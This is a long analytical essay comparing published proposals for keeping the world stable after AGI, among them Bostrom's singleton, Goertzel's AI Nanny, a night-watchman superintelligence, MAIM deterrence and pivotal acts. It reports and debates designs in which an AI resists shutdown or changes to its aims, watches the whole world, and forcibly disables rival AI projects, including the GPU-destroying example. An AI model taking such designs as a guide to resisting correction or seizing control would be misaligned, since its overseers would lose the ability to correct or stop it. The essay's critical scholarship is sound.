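# What a Stabilizing Order After AGI Must Prevent: A Comparison of Published Proposals

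## What a stabilizing order is and how its prohibitions can be compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence, sometimes abbreviated ASI, is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. A stabilizing order is any arrangement meant to keep the world safe once such systems exist, whether an agent, a treaty, a balance of forces or a set of incentives. Philosophers, AI researchers and security strategists have proposed such orders for about two decades, ranging from a single all-powerful peacekeeper to a standoff between states like the nuclear one. Each order has a prohibition list: the acts or outcomes it must prevent, whether stated or only implied.

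A stabilizing order needs a list of what it must prevent because a world can be stable against one danger and exposed to another. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) calls the world stabilized only "with respect to some vulnerability". He defines a vulnerability as a technology making the devastation of civilization extremely likely under present political conditions. He calls those conditions semi-anarchic because states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group on their territory, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

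An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues the goals that the people responsible for it intend. This definition doesn't specify who those people are. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a risk existential if it could cause the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or permanently destroy its potential to develop into something worth having. The second category includes futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently, or reaches mature technology in a form too flawed to fix. Lock-in is a choice of values, institutions or power that later generations cannot undo, and a bad one can be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives.

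A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "strategic monopoly" for nearly the same thing, and distinguishes it from a lesser lead that would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. A decisive advantage could lead to a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

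### Why aligned AI could still leave the world unstable

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that aligning superintelligence would not be enough to solve every other problem. Aligned superintelligence could solve some of them, but others would come sooner, and some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before superintelligence arrives. The paper disputes a view held by many people who expect superintelligence, that either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and the aligned systems solve the remaining problems.

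If alignment succeeds in the sense that each system does what its user wants, a mass murderer's system will do what the murderer wants. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay that an alignment researcher wrote after a week at the research group Forethought, opens with the worry that small actors could commit major acts of bioterrorism if many people have access to powerful AI. Bostrom expects someone to try because, in a large enough population, some fraction will choose almost any act, however self-defeating. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this "apocalyptic residual", which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The fraction is a guess, but the argument would hold with a much smaller one if a single successful attack were enough to cause a catastrophe.

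Keeping powerful AI in a few hands reduces that danger but increases another. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival can control its AI. Losing control would put everyone's survival at stake, while a rival that keeps control may be able to dictate terms. Alignment removes only the first threat and makes the second more realistic, because an obedient superintelligence is more useful for conquest than an unreliable one.

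States have considered extreme measures out of fear before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. According to Bostrom, many strategists think the Cold War rivalry calmed because, by the mid-1960s, both superpowers could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, thanks largely to missile submarines that an attacker could not find. He then imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, so that whoever strikes first survives more or less unscathed. Hendrycks and colleagues list such a "transparent ocean" among the weapons that advanced AI might make possible. They present it only as a possibility, but a state might act on the suspicion alone.

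The remaining source of trouble is choices that nobody can reverse, and the pace of change matters here. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that AI able to replace human researchers would compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They conservatively estimate that this would require a 10,000-fold increase in AI research effort over a decade, while extrapolating current trends past human parity gives at least a ten-billion-fold increase. To show how such a pace would affect decisions, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The projected increase in research effort far exceeds the required one, but the calculation depends on trends continuing beyond anything yet observed.

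A slower world would not be safe from this either. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked best at the time but was in fact dismal, and the genie would carry it out despite being as aligned as anything could be.

These arguments do not prove that the world after AGI would be unstable. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but holds that nobody should feel confident that it is false. It still seems safe to conclude that alignment alone would not remove the dangers above, because alignment concerns whether AI does what someone wants, and every one of those dangers starts from what people want or fear.

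### Translating unlike proposals

The proposed remedies are different kinds of thing, so comparing their lists of prohibitions directly would mislead. The night-watchman essay describes an enforcing agent, a superintelligent system whose mandate is limited to keeping the peace between states and protecting its ability to do so. Alignment researchers use "pivotal act" to mean one large beneficial action, usually done with powerful AI, that decisively improves the world's prospects, above all by stopping others from deploying a catastrophic AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Defensive stability is a military balance in which defence reliably beats attack and each side can verify that the other's forces are defensive.

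Other proposals describe a condition worth reaching but leave open who should secure it. Existential security is a lasting state of very low existential risk. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, William MacAskill coins the word viatopia for an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Eric Drexler's Paretotopia is a future in which nearly every party gains so much that fighting over shares isn't worth the risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead list grand challenges, which are developments that force consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions.

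These proposals can be compared by listing what must not happen for each to count as having worked. For an enforcing agent, the list comes from its mandate. For a deterrence regime, it includes whatever draws retaliation and whatever would break the deterrence. For a target condition, it includes anything that would knock society off course. An inventory needs the most care because some of its entries are not bad things. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, include abundance among their grand challenges, but they plainly do not want to prevent it. Any prohibition would concern some way of mishandling abundance, which a reader has to find in their argument.

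The table lists the main texts that supply definitions or prohibitions.

| Author | Text | Year | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom | *What is a Singleton?* | 2005 | Definition of a type of world order, with its advantages and risks |
| Bostrom | *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* | 2012 | Classification of outcomes to avoid |
| Bostrom | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* | 2019 | Typology of dangers and of the powers needed to contain them |
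| Hendrycks and colleagues | *Superintelligence Strategy* | 2025 | Deterrence regime, joined to nonproliferation and competitiveness |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 2025 | Inventory of problems |
| An alignment researcher | *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* | 2025 or later | Enforcing agent |
| MacAskill | Forethought essay on viatopia | 2025 or later | Target condition |

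### Five labels, tried on an engineered pandemic

Five labels record how a proposal treats a given prohibition once someone has translated it.

- Stated: the text names the act or outcome as something to prevent.
- Implied: the text does not name it, but something the proposal requires would fail if it happened.
- Left to incentives: the proposal relies on actors finding the act unprofitable, and nobody steps in against one who does it anyway.
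- Silent: neither the text nor anything the proposal requires settles the matter.
- Rejected: the text considers the prohibition and argues against it. Bostrom, for example, rejects a halt to all technological development, since permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

It is easy to label a prohibition "implied" when the proposal is actually silent on it. A fair test is whether the reader can name the specific requirement of the proposal that would fail without the prohibition. Deterrence also needs a rule, since a threat works by changing incentives. A prohibition counts as "stated" if the proposal names an act and expects some party to move against whoever commits it, as MAIM does with bids for dominance.

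A small group might engineer a pathogen and release it. Bostrom considers nearly this case, in which a semi-skilled team of five works for a year. If the team produces one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If it produces a germ that can kill billions from a single point of release, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because one success anywhere is enough. The label for this case is "stated". Bostrom explicitly declines to rely on incentives, arguing that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence is inadequate even if every perpetrator is certain to get caught.

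He is almost as pessimistic about shrinking the number of people who would try. He suggests that halving it might reduce this type of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take for a new technology to devastate civilization, and the plausible answers span several orders of magnitude. Halving the number changes it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a three-order range and 5 per cent of a six-order range.

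The night-watchman essay is also labeled "stated" because it gives a terrorist who releases a virus as an example of what the system must stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse state the danger too, listing bioweapons among the destructive technologies to prepare for, but they don't name an enforcer. Viatopia is labeled "implied" because MacAskill lists very low levels of catastrophic risk among the conditions it could include, and a world in which five people can start such a pandemic does not meet that condition.

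The label for *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on whether it is applied to the whole strategy or only to MAIM, its best-known part. The whole strategy prohibits the pandemic, but MAIM alone would not stop the group of five. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM constrains the intent of superpowers and works only if dangerous AI capabilities stay with rational actors. Terrorists are less predictable, so the strategy has a separate part, nonproliferation, which aims to keep AI chips, model weights and weaponizable capabilities out of their hands.

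Paretotopia, at least as MacAskill summarizes Drexler, relies on incentives, because for most people securing some share of the coming abundance matters far more than enlarging that share. An incentive that holds for most people is a sound basis for peace between large coalitions, but it offers little protection against an attack that needs only five recruits.

Each label should also have a threshold. The 2019 paper defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. A pandemic that killed 1.5 billion people would meet that threshold, but it would not be an existential catastrophe under the 2012 definition if civilization recovered with its prospects intact.

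### What silence means

In the 2005 note on singletons, Bostrom lists problems that a single top-level agency could solve, among them arms races and a wasteful race to colonize space. A pandemic released by a small group is not on the list, so the label is "silent". In 2019 he based an argument for worldwide surveillance on such cases. The 2005 note was about a different subject, so its silence doesn't show that he was once content to let them happen.

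A proposal may also leave out a problem because another institution is expected to handle it. The night-watchman system would not police one-off murders, because its designer expects nation-states to deal with them as usual. An omission can also be a bargaining tactic, since rival powers will accept a short mandate more readily than a long one. Sometimes an author has not thought of the problem. One reply to the night-watchman essay names two catastrophes that could still occur under the system, the gradual disempowerment of humanity and AI-driven propaganda. The respondent doubts that extending the mandate to propaganda would be safe, because a slightly wrong line between legitimate and illegitimate influence could itself become locked in.

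So a blank entry should stay blank until the text gives a reason to fill it. The omission still matters in practice because an enforcer that nobody can overrule may go unchecked when it acts outside its mandate, even if its designers hoped otherwise.

### Temporary and permanent orders

What an order must prohibit depends partly on how long it should last. The night-watchman system is transitional, and the major powers could amend or retire it by consensus. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". Viatopia is by definition a waystation. A singleton, however, might be "perpetually stable", in Bostrom's words, if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge.

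Bostrom compares the present human condition to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can sit safely on the launch pad for a long time or coast safely in space, but hovering burns the fuel it needs to get away. A temporary order is meant to get humanity through this unstable stage, so its list of prohibitions can be short, covering only what could be fatal before the order ends or settle the long-term future early. It can also err toward forbidding too much, because a mistaken ban only causes delay. Bostrom considers even a delay of several million years brief compared with the future at stake, though people waiting for a cure may disagree.

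A permanent order has no successor to correct it, so its list of prohibitions must cover slow dangers that a short-lived order could leave to its successor, such as competition among machine intelligences that gradually erodes whatever people value. Excessive bans are also dangerous, because a permanent ban on something good locks in its loss. The order must also include safeguards against dangers it creates itself. Bostrom warns that coordination strong enough to monitor the entire world population would create existential risks of its own, including a repressive regime that nobody could remove.

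A stabilizing order that ends on a fixed date can end before the danger does. Bostrom writes of vulnerabilities that open and close. A world in which anyone can make a plague becomes safe again once an affordable defence exists, but it stays vulnerable for good if no defence is possible. An order can also last too long. If ending the night watchman requires a consensus of the major powers, one power that prefers the status quo can keep it in place indefinitely, along with prohibitions that were written for a transition.

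## Minimal singletons: one power that only keeps the peace

Some proposals would place a single agency above every state and limit it mostly to preventing catastrophes. Such an agency would be a kind of singleton. In his 2005 note on the term, Bostrom says a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

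Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code, if people enforced it well enough that holdouts found it in their interest to join. A world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach, presumably because it would not control them.

The minimal singleton is a machine that people would hardly notice from day to day. Bostrom describes it as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security. He cautions against assuming that it would share the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as a tendency to expand their own powers, but he claims only that some singletons might lack those vices.

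### Four problems, and one that is missing

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on four coordination problems that may have no solution while many independent agencies share the top level.

- Arms races could end in enormous destruction or extinction, especially with future weapons based on nanotechnology. They are costly even if no war follows.
- A race to colonize space could burn up resources that everyone might have shared. Bostrom takes this from a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that outcome in the absence of a singleton.
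- A state, an elite group or one person could gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous wealth. The winner might then form a singleton, but Bostrom thinks that one created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.
- Evolution could lead to a radically dystopian world, since nothing guarantees that competition favours traits anyone values. A singleton could change which traits succeed.

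Uncontrolled superintelligence is not among the four. The note mentions superintelligence as a possible singleton and as a source of someone's technological lead, but never as an accident for a singleton to prevent. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, does cover this danger, saying that a friendly AI could form a singleton and prevent unfriendly ones from arising.

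Bostrom's minimal singleton probably could not solve all the problems he gives as reasons for having a singleton. Of those problems, only the arms races are a matter of keeping the peace in the ordinary sense. Steering a whole population's evolution would probably take a far more intrusive agency than a subtle enforcer.

### The AI Nanny and preventive policing

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine that would protect humanity from its own technology while people work out how to build something better. It would be roughly as much smarter than humans as humans are than apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive number of robots.

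Most of the Nanny's preset goals restrain the machine. It has strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly raising its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It must stay open to the suggestion that it is misreading its goals. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary, it must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Its other goals are to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job, and to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of common goods such as food and housing.

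A machine whose job is to end disease does more than keep the peace. Preventing war is not among its stated goals, though its mandate against involuntary death implies it. Goertzel is more explicit about small groups, asking what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training could do if they joined forces with terrorists, now and a couple of decades later.

His argument has five premises. The first three are that nobody can feasibly halt technological progress, that causing destruction takes fewer and fewer resources, and that people are losing the capacity to monitor dangerous work. The fourth is that a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity, meaning a transformation of the world by vastly superhuman intelligence. The fifth is that a permanent brake on new technology is undesirable. *Should Humanity Build a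 Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a journal article on the same idea, also considers a Nanny that delays the Singularity permanently, which the fifth premise would rule out.

The claim that a Nanny is easier to build drew the most direct objection. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a friendly AI. One of these is keeping a system's goals stable while it radically rewrites itself. Goertzel considers that problem very hard, and his Nanny avoids it by not rewriting itself that way. This seems to answer part of the objection, but a machine that controls the world's robots still needs the right goals from the start. Goertzel offers only "Oops" in reply to his own example, in which someone notices a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny takes over,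 when nobody can undo the mistake.

Bostrom's 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, specifies powers and leaves open who should hold them. A vulnerable world would need preventive policing that can intercept individuals and small groups before they act, and global governance strong enough to solve coordination problems between states. Separate policing by each state would not be enough, because one state's failure could expose all the others and because states can themselves be the danger. To show what reliable policing might take, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with software screening the recordings for signs of a plot. He does not call for anyone to build such a system now.

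The resulting mandate is open-ended because nobody knows which technology will turn out to be devastating. The police would have to be able to stop any activity that a new discovery makes dangerous.

### What the night watchman would forbid

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* takes its model from the night-watchman state, an idea in political philosophy that Robert Nozick popularized. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, and keeps its monopoly on force so that it can continue to protect them. The essay applies both functions at the level of states. Its author learned after writing it that Drexler and the researcher David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022, under essentially the same name.

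The proposal suits a situation in which the United States and China, or similar powers, are racing towards superintelligence and developers have largely solved alignment. The powers expect superintelligence within a year or two of a time when people still make most important decisions without much AI help. The watchman could then be the centrepiece of a treaty that ends the race.

The watchman's main duty is to prevent large-scale aggression and catastrophe, including invasions, genocide and bioterrorism. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. This requires surveillance, which the author treats as a means to prevention and wants to keep as unintrusive as possible. Armies are easy to spot, and the author guesses that spotting a bioterrorist,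 though harder, is "ultimately not that hard".

The watchman must also stop rival superintelligences from undoing its work. It would either block the training runs that might produce them or audit the systems to check that they would do nothing it would act to prevent. States may still want powerful AI, so the watchman would keep improving itself to raise the level of capability it can safely allow others. It might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy. Goertzel's Nanny would barely increase its own intelligence, which would also limit everyone else's. The watchman avoids that limit, but its goals must remain stable through the kind of self-modification that Goertzel considered too hard to attempt.

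A related duty is to prevent anyone from shutting the watchman down or changing its aims, except through procedures its founders agree on in advance. The proposal would make those procedures demanding but would not name today's great powers in them, since a treaty giving the United States and China special standing could outlast their importance.

The watchman would also stop premature claims to space. If Singapore traded something on Earth for a large part of the reachable universe and launched probes to settle it, the watchman would stop the probes. It would also prevent other kinds of early lock-in, such as authoritarian rule that AI makes permanent, and underhanded negotiation, above all extortion. The essay's example of extortion is the United States threatening Muslim countries with drawings of Muhammad unless they sign a deal.

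States still handle everything else, including ordinary crime, new technology and their dealings with one another. They could even form a world government, which the watchman would allow as long as nobody used coercion to create it.

The table compares this mandate with the two earlier ones.

| Act or outcome | Bostrom's 2005 note | AI Nanny | Night watchman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War between great powers | Stated, through arms races | Implied | Stated |
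| Catastrophic attack by a small group | Stated if the group has a decisive technological lead, otherwise silent | Stated | Stated |
| Uncontrolled superintelligence | Silent | Stated | Stated |
| Tampering with the enforcer | Stated | Implied | Stated |
| A scramble for space | Stated | Silent | Stated |
| Harmful evolutionary pathways | Stated | Silent | Silent |
| Disease and scarcity | Silent | Stated | Silent |
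| Extortion in negotiations | Silent | Silent | Stated |

### Which duties follow from keeping the peace

Keeping the peace includes any duty without which the peace would probably fail. Stopping invasions and engineered plagues clearly qualifies. Blocking hostile superintelligences and resisting tampering also qualify, because a singleton that loses its superiority can no longer protect anyone.

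Genocide is a harder case because a mandate limited to peace between states would not cover it. A government that murders a minority inside its own borders need not threaten any other state. The essay includes genocide anyway, so the watchman would protect people as well as borders. One commenter asks what would happen if the victims tried to secede, and whether the watchman would let other states intervene. The essay would leave unclear cases to a panel of people or AIs, or to the watchman's simulation of such a panel. A third option is the watchman's estimate of a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their strength, but such a bargain would offer little to a persecuted minority.

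The ban on premature claims to space rests on fairness. Such claims are compared to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other major powers all its parts of Canada in exchange for the Milky Way. That treaty would be illegitimate today because its signatories did not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving away. Neither reason concerns violence. Peacekeeping would support only a narrower ban on colonies beyond the singleton's reach, because they could build weapons or AI that nobody on Earth could stop.

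Another commenter thinks the space duty is unnecessary because later powers would ignore an absurd old claim. Spain and Portugal kept renegotiating the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the newly discovered lands between them, but the rest of the world took almost no notice of it. The commenter seems right about claims on paper, but a country whose probes had already arrived would be much harder to ignore.

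The duty to prevent permanent authoritarian rule also relies on a value besides peace, which is that people should stay free to change their government. Peace alone would not justify the duty, because a dictatorship with AI police could live at peace with its neighbours forever. The duty also interferes deeply in matters that the proposal otherwise leaves to states, and authoritarian governments would be among those invited to sign.

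Extortion backed by a threat of invasion needs no separate rule, since the invasion would fail. A threat to publish offensive drawings involves no violence, so the duty to stop it must come from a view about fair bargaining. As one commenter points out, most negotiation uses leverage, and few states would want a machine to decide which kinds are underhanded.

Another drawback of adding prohibitions to the list is that each one widens the audit, because the watchman checks other superintelligences for anything it would prevent. A system that negotiates on behalf of a government could pass an inspection for bioweapons and still fail one for extortion.

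The list can also fall short of peace, as the case of Taiwan shows. The author would prefer that China never invade the island, but would accept an explicit exception if China refused to sign without one. That exception would still need interpreting, because China might send police to arrest people there instead of sending soldiers, a possibility a commenter raises. "Minimal" therefore describes the mandate only loosely, since several duties go beyond peace and the final text might still permit a major war.

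### Minimal aims, extensive powers

A short list of aims can still require enormous powers. Five people working on a pathogen in a private building leave far fewer traces than an army on a border, and Bostrom meant his cameras and microphones for this kind of case. A "minimally intrusive" singleton must still be as intrusive as the most easily hidden threat requires, so a great deal depends on the author's guess that detection will not be hard.

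One commenter proposes AI inspectors that search only for self-replicating weapons. Their operators would erase the inspectors' memories after each search, so that only the official report got out. Another commenter answers that people have no reason to trust such a promise by default, and that even an honest programme would set a precedent that governments would be tempted to extend. Laboratories could also inspect one another by consent, which might reassure them but would do little to stop someone who can make the weapon cheaply and in private.

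Some catastrophes involve no violence, so preventing them would fall outside the watchman's job. One is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over the work that made governments and companies depend on them. The commenter who raises this adds that enforced peace might help, because states would feel less pressure to compete economically. It might, but companies would still compete, and so would states that want wealth for its own sake. Stopping gradual disempowerment directly would take something like the power in Bostrom's fourth problem, the ability to change what competition rewards.

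The same commenter imagines an American superintelligence ordered to disrupt Chinese culture, or the reverse. The essay has no explicit rule against this. The commenter's worry about where to draw the line also applies to the ban on extortion. It is hard to defend a mandate as the minimum if it covers a threat to publish drawings but not a campaign to break up a society.

### Why the major powers might agree

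The author expects the major powers to accept some version of the watchman because each wants to survive a dangerous period. The powers would first negotiate a document setting out the watchman's duties, similar to the specifications AI companies write for their models' behaviour. They would then need enough access to the training process to confirm that the system follows the document and contains no backdoor. The author thinks it reasonable to expect conditions about half that good, with the powers mostly trusting the process.

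The proposed precedent is the United States Constitution. The states disagreed about the slave trade and representation, but they compromised because almost any union was better for them than none. This is decent evidence that a strong common interest can overcome serious disputes. It is weaker evidence that such a compromise will keep the peace, since slavery survived and the states fought a civil war over it 74 years later.

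Commenters are more doubtful. One believes that no major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. Another observes that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges and could already bind themselves to punish certain acts with the weapons they have. In this commenter's view, the states lack agreement about what to commit to, and a superintelligence would not create it. But the same commenter sees a possible advantage in a machine that carries out a rule without exploiting its position, for instance by using surveillance only for its stated purpose.

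Checking the document might not establish that. Another reply cites emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model to misbehave on a narrow task can change its behaviour much more widely. The commenter infers that a watchman would probably have many values besides peacekeeping, and that the signatories would know it.

Banning war would also change how states bargain. A state that dislikes a proposed deal can refuse it and, at the extreme, fight. The watchman would have to replace this fallback, which negotiators call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The new fallback would shape every later agreement, including any agreement to retire the watchman. One commenter suggests that present property rights without war might serve as the fallback on Earth. Space has no owners and so no such starting point, and a power that expects to lose from the rule chosen there may object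 to the whole scheme.

The author hopes to postpone such questions until people have much wiser advisers and time for a long reflection on what they want. But the founders would still need a rule for the meantime, and they would have to settle it at the start. A rule that nobody may claim space until everyone agrees would favor the powers that are content to wait over those that aren't, though the founders might still choose it.

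### When the peacekeeper goes bad

Bostrom himself warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". In a world of many states, several things limit the damage one bad government can do. Its people may emigrate, its rivals may overtake it, better technology may filter in from abroad, and more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. Other states may invade or intervene.

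A night watchman would leave most of these protections in place between states, but it would remove the last one. A government that abused its people without committing genocide would be safe from foreign armies, and only the vague duty against lock-in might give the watchman a reason to act. If the watchman went bad, none of the protections would apply, because no other society would be outside its reach.

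Goertzel argues that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. He concedes that it might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of listening to correction, and that an AI could be harder to turn into a Nanny if its designers understood its inner workings poorly. When he raised this second difficulty in 2011, he had close copies of the human brain in mind, and he expected systems with explicitly written goals to arrive first. Today's leading models are trained neural networks whose workings their makers only partly understand, so the harder case seems to apply to them.

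As one remedy, the author suggests dividing the watchman into separate systems, with one to decide on an action, another to check that it falls within the mandate, and a third to carry it out. A commenter would rather have several watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to the territory that suited them.

An essay in Palladium, a political magazine, argues that divisions of this kind would arise anyway and would be fatal. According to the essay, a power that rules everything faces no outside threat, so its parts have no pressing reason to cooperate, and each starts to seek independence even if they all share the same ultimate values. The essay adds that researchers spent about twenty years looking for a mathematical design that would provably preserve an agent's goals and unity, and failed. That failure shows that nobody can guarantee stability, not that stability is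 impossible. A transitional watchman also needs to hold together only until the transition ends.

The objection is stronger against one of the fallback plans in the night-watchman essay. If the United States and China could not agree on a single system, a Chinese watchman might oversee America and its allies while an American one oversaw the rest of the world. The American system might then try to stop an invasion of Taiwan while the Chinese system tried to stop it from interfering. The essay leaves open how they would resolve this conflict.

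## Pivotal acts and treaty bans: stopping rival AI projects as the whole mandate

The night watchman would have to recognize invasions, engineered plagues and extortion, perhaps for decades. Some alignment researchers doubt that anyone could safely give the first powerful AI such a complicated job. They would use it only to stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone, and leave other questions for later. Others want governments to reach the same result by treaty, without building the powerful AI.

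### What counts as a pivotal act

Such a use of AI would be a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Before November 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters, such as an AI wiping out humanity. Researchers often needed a term for the beneficial acts alone, so an editor narrowed the entry to events that secure a good outcome or make one much more likely.

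The entry warns against stretching the term "pivotal act", because almost any research can look relevant to saving the world if enough uncertain steps are allowed in between. For example, a machine that can only report whether chosen theorems have proofs would advance mathematics, which may help with alignment, but the contest between AI projects would go on as before. By contrast, an AI that scanned fifty researchers' brains and ran them as software at 10,000 times normal speed would give them about 27 years to work on alignment each day, so rival projects could no longer hurry them. They might still fail, but the entry counts this as pivotal because it changes what the outcome depends on.

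Arbital also compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are fatal ones. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but not pivotal, and dealing 1 per cent more slowly would not be pivotal either.

The forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) criticizes people for applying the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replies that a delay can qualify if there is a plan for using the time. For example, six years is enough if another plan would save the world as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI. Without such a plan, the same danger returns when the delay ends.

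### Why the first safe system would have to stop the others

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could still destroy the world by building an uncontrolled superintelligence. The argument for a pivotal act is that someone must end this period deliberately:

1. Alignment is very hard, so most projects that build superintelligence will lose control of it.
2. Several projects will reach that point within a few years of one another.
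3. One uncontrolled superintelligence is enough to kill everyone.
4. A careful project that aligns its own system has therefore saved nobody unless it also stops the careless ones.

The conclusion needs every premise. If alignment were manageable, most later projects would be safe too. The third premise also assumes that people with aligned AI could not contain a hostile system that someone else built later. If they could, the first safe project would not have to shut down the rest.

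Commenters on the 2022 post disagree about whether to look for a single decisive act at all. One compares AI to a nuclear power plant. Heroic firefighters might save a failing reactor, but most of the plant's safety comes from layers of protection that keep small failures from spreading. This commenter expects developers to have growing reasons to align their systems, since aligned systems may perform better, but says those reasons may perhaps not be strong enough. An opponent answers that AGI destroys the world by default and that no gradual process leads away from that outcome. The opponent adds that people can't use a general rule against relying on heroics to determine whether they are facing an exception. That seems right, but it does not show that AI is an exception. The reactor is a good model only if people can survive early failures and learn from them, which returns the argument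 to the third premise.

### A narrow task still needs a powerful system

The mandate is limited to stopping rival projects because a narrower task should need less alignment. An AI has to know what people value to build a good future, but to disable other people's AI projects it only needs to understand its instructions, carry them out and stop. According to Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would let people build a system that does only that act and is much safer as a result.

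The task still requires some value judgements. One candidate on the entry's list is a limited AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with "acceptable amounts of collateral damage", and somebody has to decide what is acceptable. An AI that wrecked every data centre might also bring down hospitals and banks, and an instruction to spare them would need its own exceptions. Still, this requires far fewer judgements than the night watchman would need to police extortion.

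The other difficulty is how much power a pivotal act requires. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI too weak to hurt anyone is also too weak to stop every other AI project on Earth. If a harmless system could do it, people could probably do it already. He illustrates the required power with an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI training runs, though he doesn't propose this as a plan. An AI able to reach all those chips could presumably reach every person too.

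This is unproven, since it is partly an inference from failed attempts to name a weak pivotal act. The Arbital entry leaves open that someone may find a spectacular use for the theorem-checking machine. But if Yudkowsky is right, a narrower mandate reduces how much the AI must understand about human values while leaving it almost as capable of killing people. The first project to attempt a pivotal act would then take the same risk it wants to stop other projects from taking.

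### What the plan does to rivals

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects that intending a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. A project that plans to shut down all others by force, even without bloodshed, gives them reason to distrust it, hide their work and race. Cooperation on safety becomes harder because any information the others share might help that project shut them down.

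A forum post titled *Claim* models the racing part of this objection as a small game. Two equally capable agents decide whether to pursue AI aggressively. If neither does, each gets 0. If either does, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that gives both −1. If there is no catastrophe, the agent that builds the first friendly AI gets *u*₁ and the other gets a smaller payoff, *u*₂. The winner immediately controls all other AI development, which amounts to a pivotal act.

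An agent that races alone has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*)*u*₁ − *p*. If winning is as good as catastrophe is bad (*u*₁ = 1), racing alone makes sense only when the chance of catastrophe is below one half. Once the other agent is racing, staying out gives (1 − *p*)*u*₂ − *p*, while joining gives (1 − *p*)(*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 − *p* if each racer is equally likely to win. Because *u*₁ is larger than *u*₂, joining is better whenever *p* is below 1, even at 90 per cent.

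The promised pivotal act makes joining the race so attractive because the winner stops everyone else. The world therefore takes the gamble only once, and a second racer adds no danger. If each project had to take its own gamble, joining would add to the risk, giving agents a reason to hold back. Among other simplifications, both agents in the model are equally careful, and racing harder does not raise *p*. A project that is safer than its rivals has a better case for racing than either agent in the game, but its rivals may also believe that they are the safer ones.

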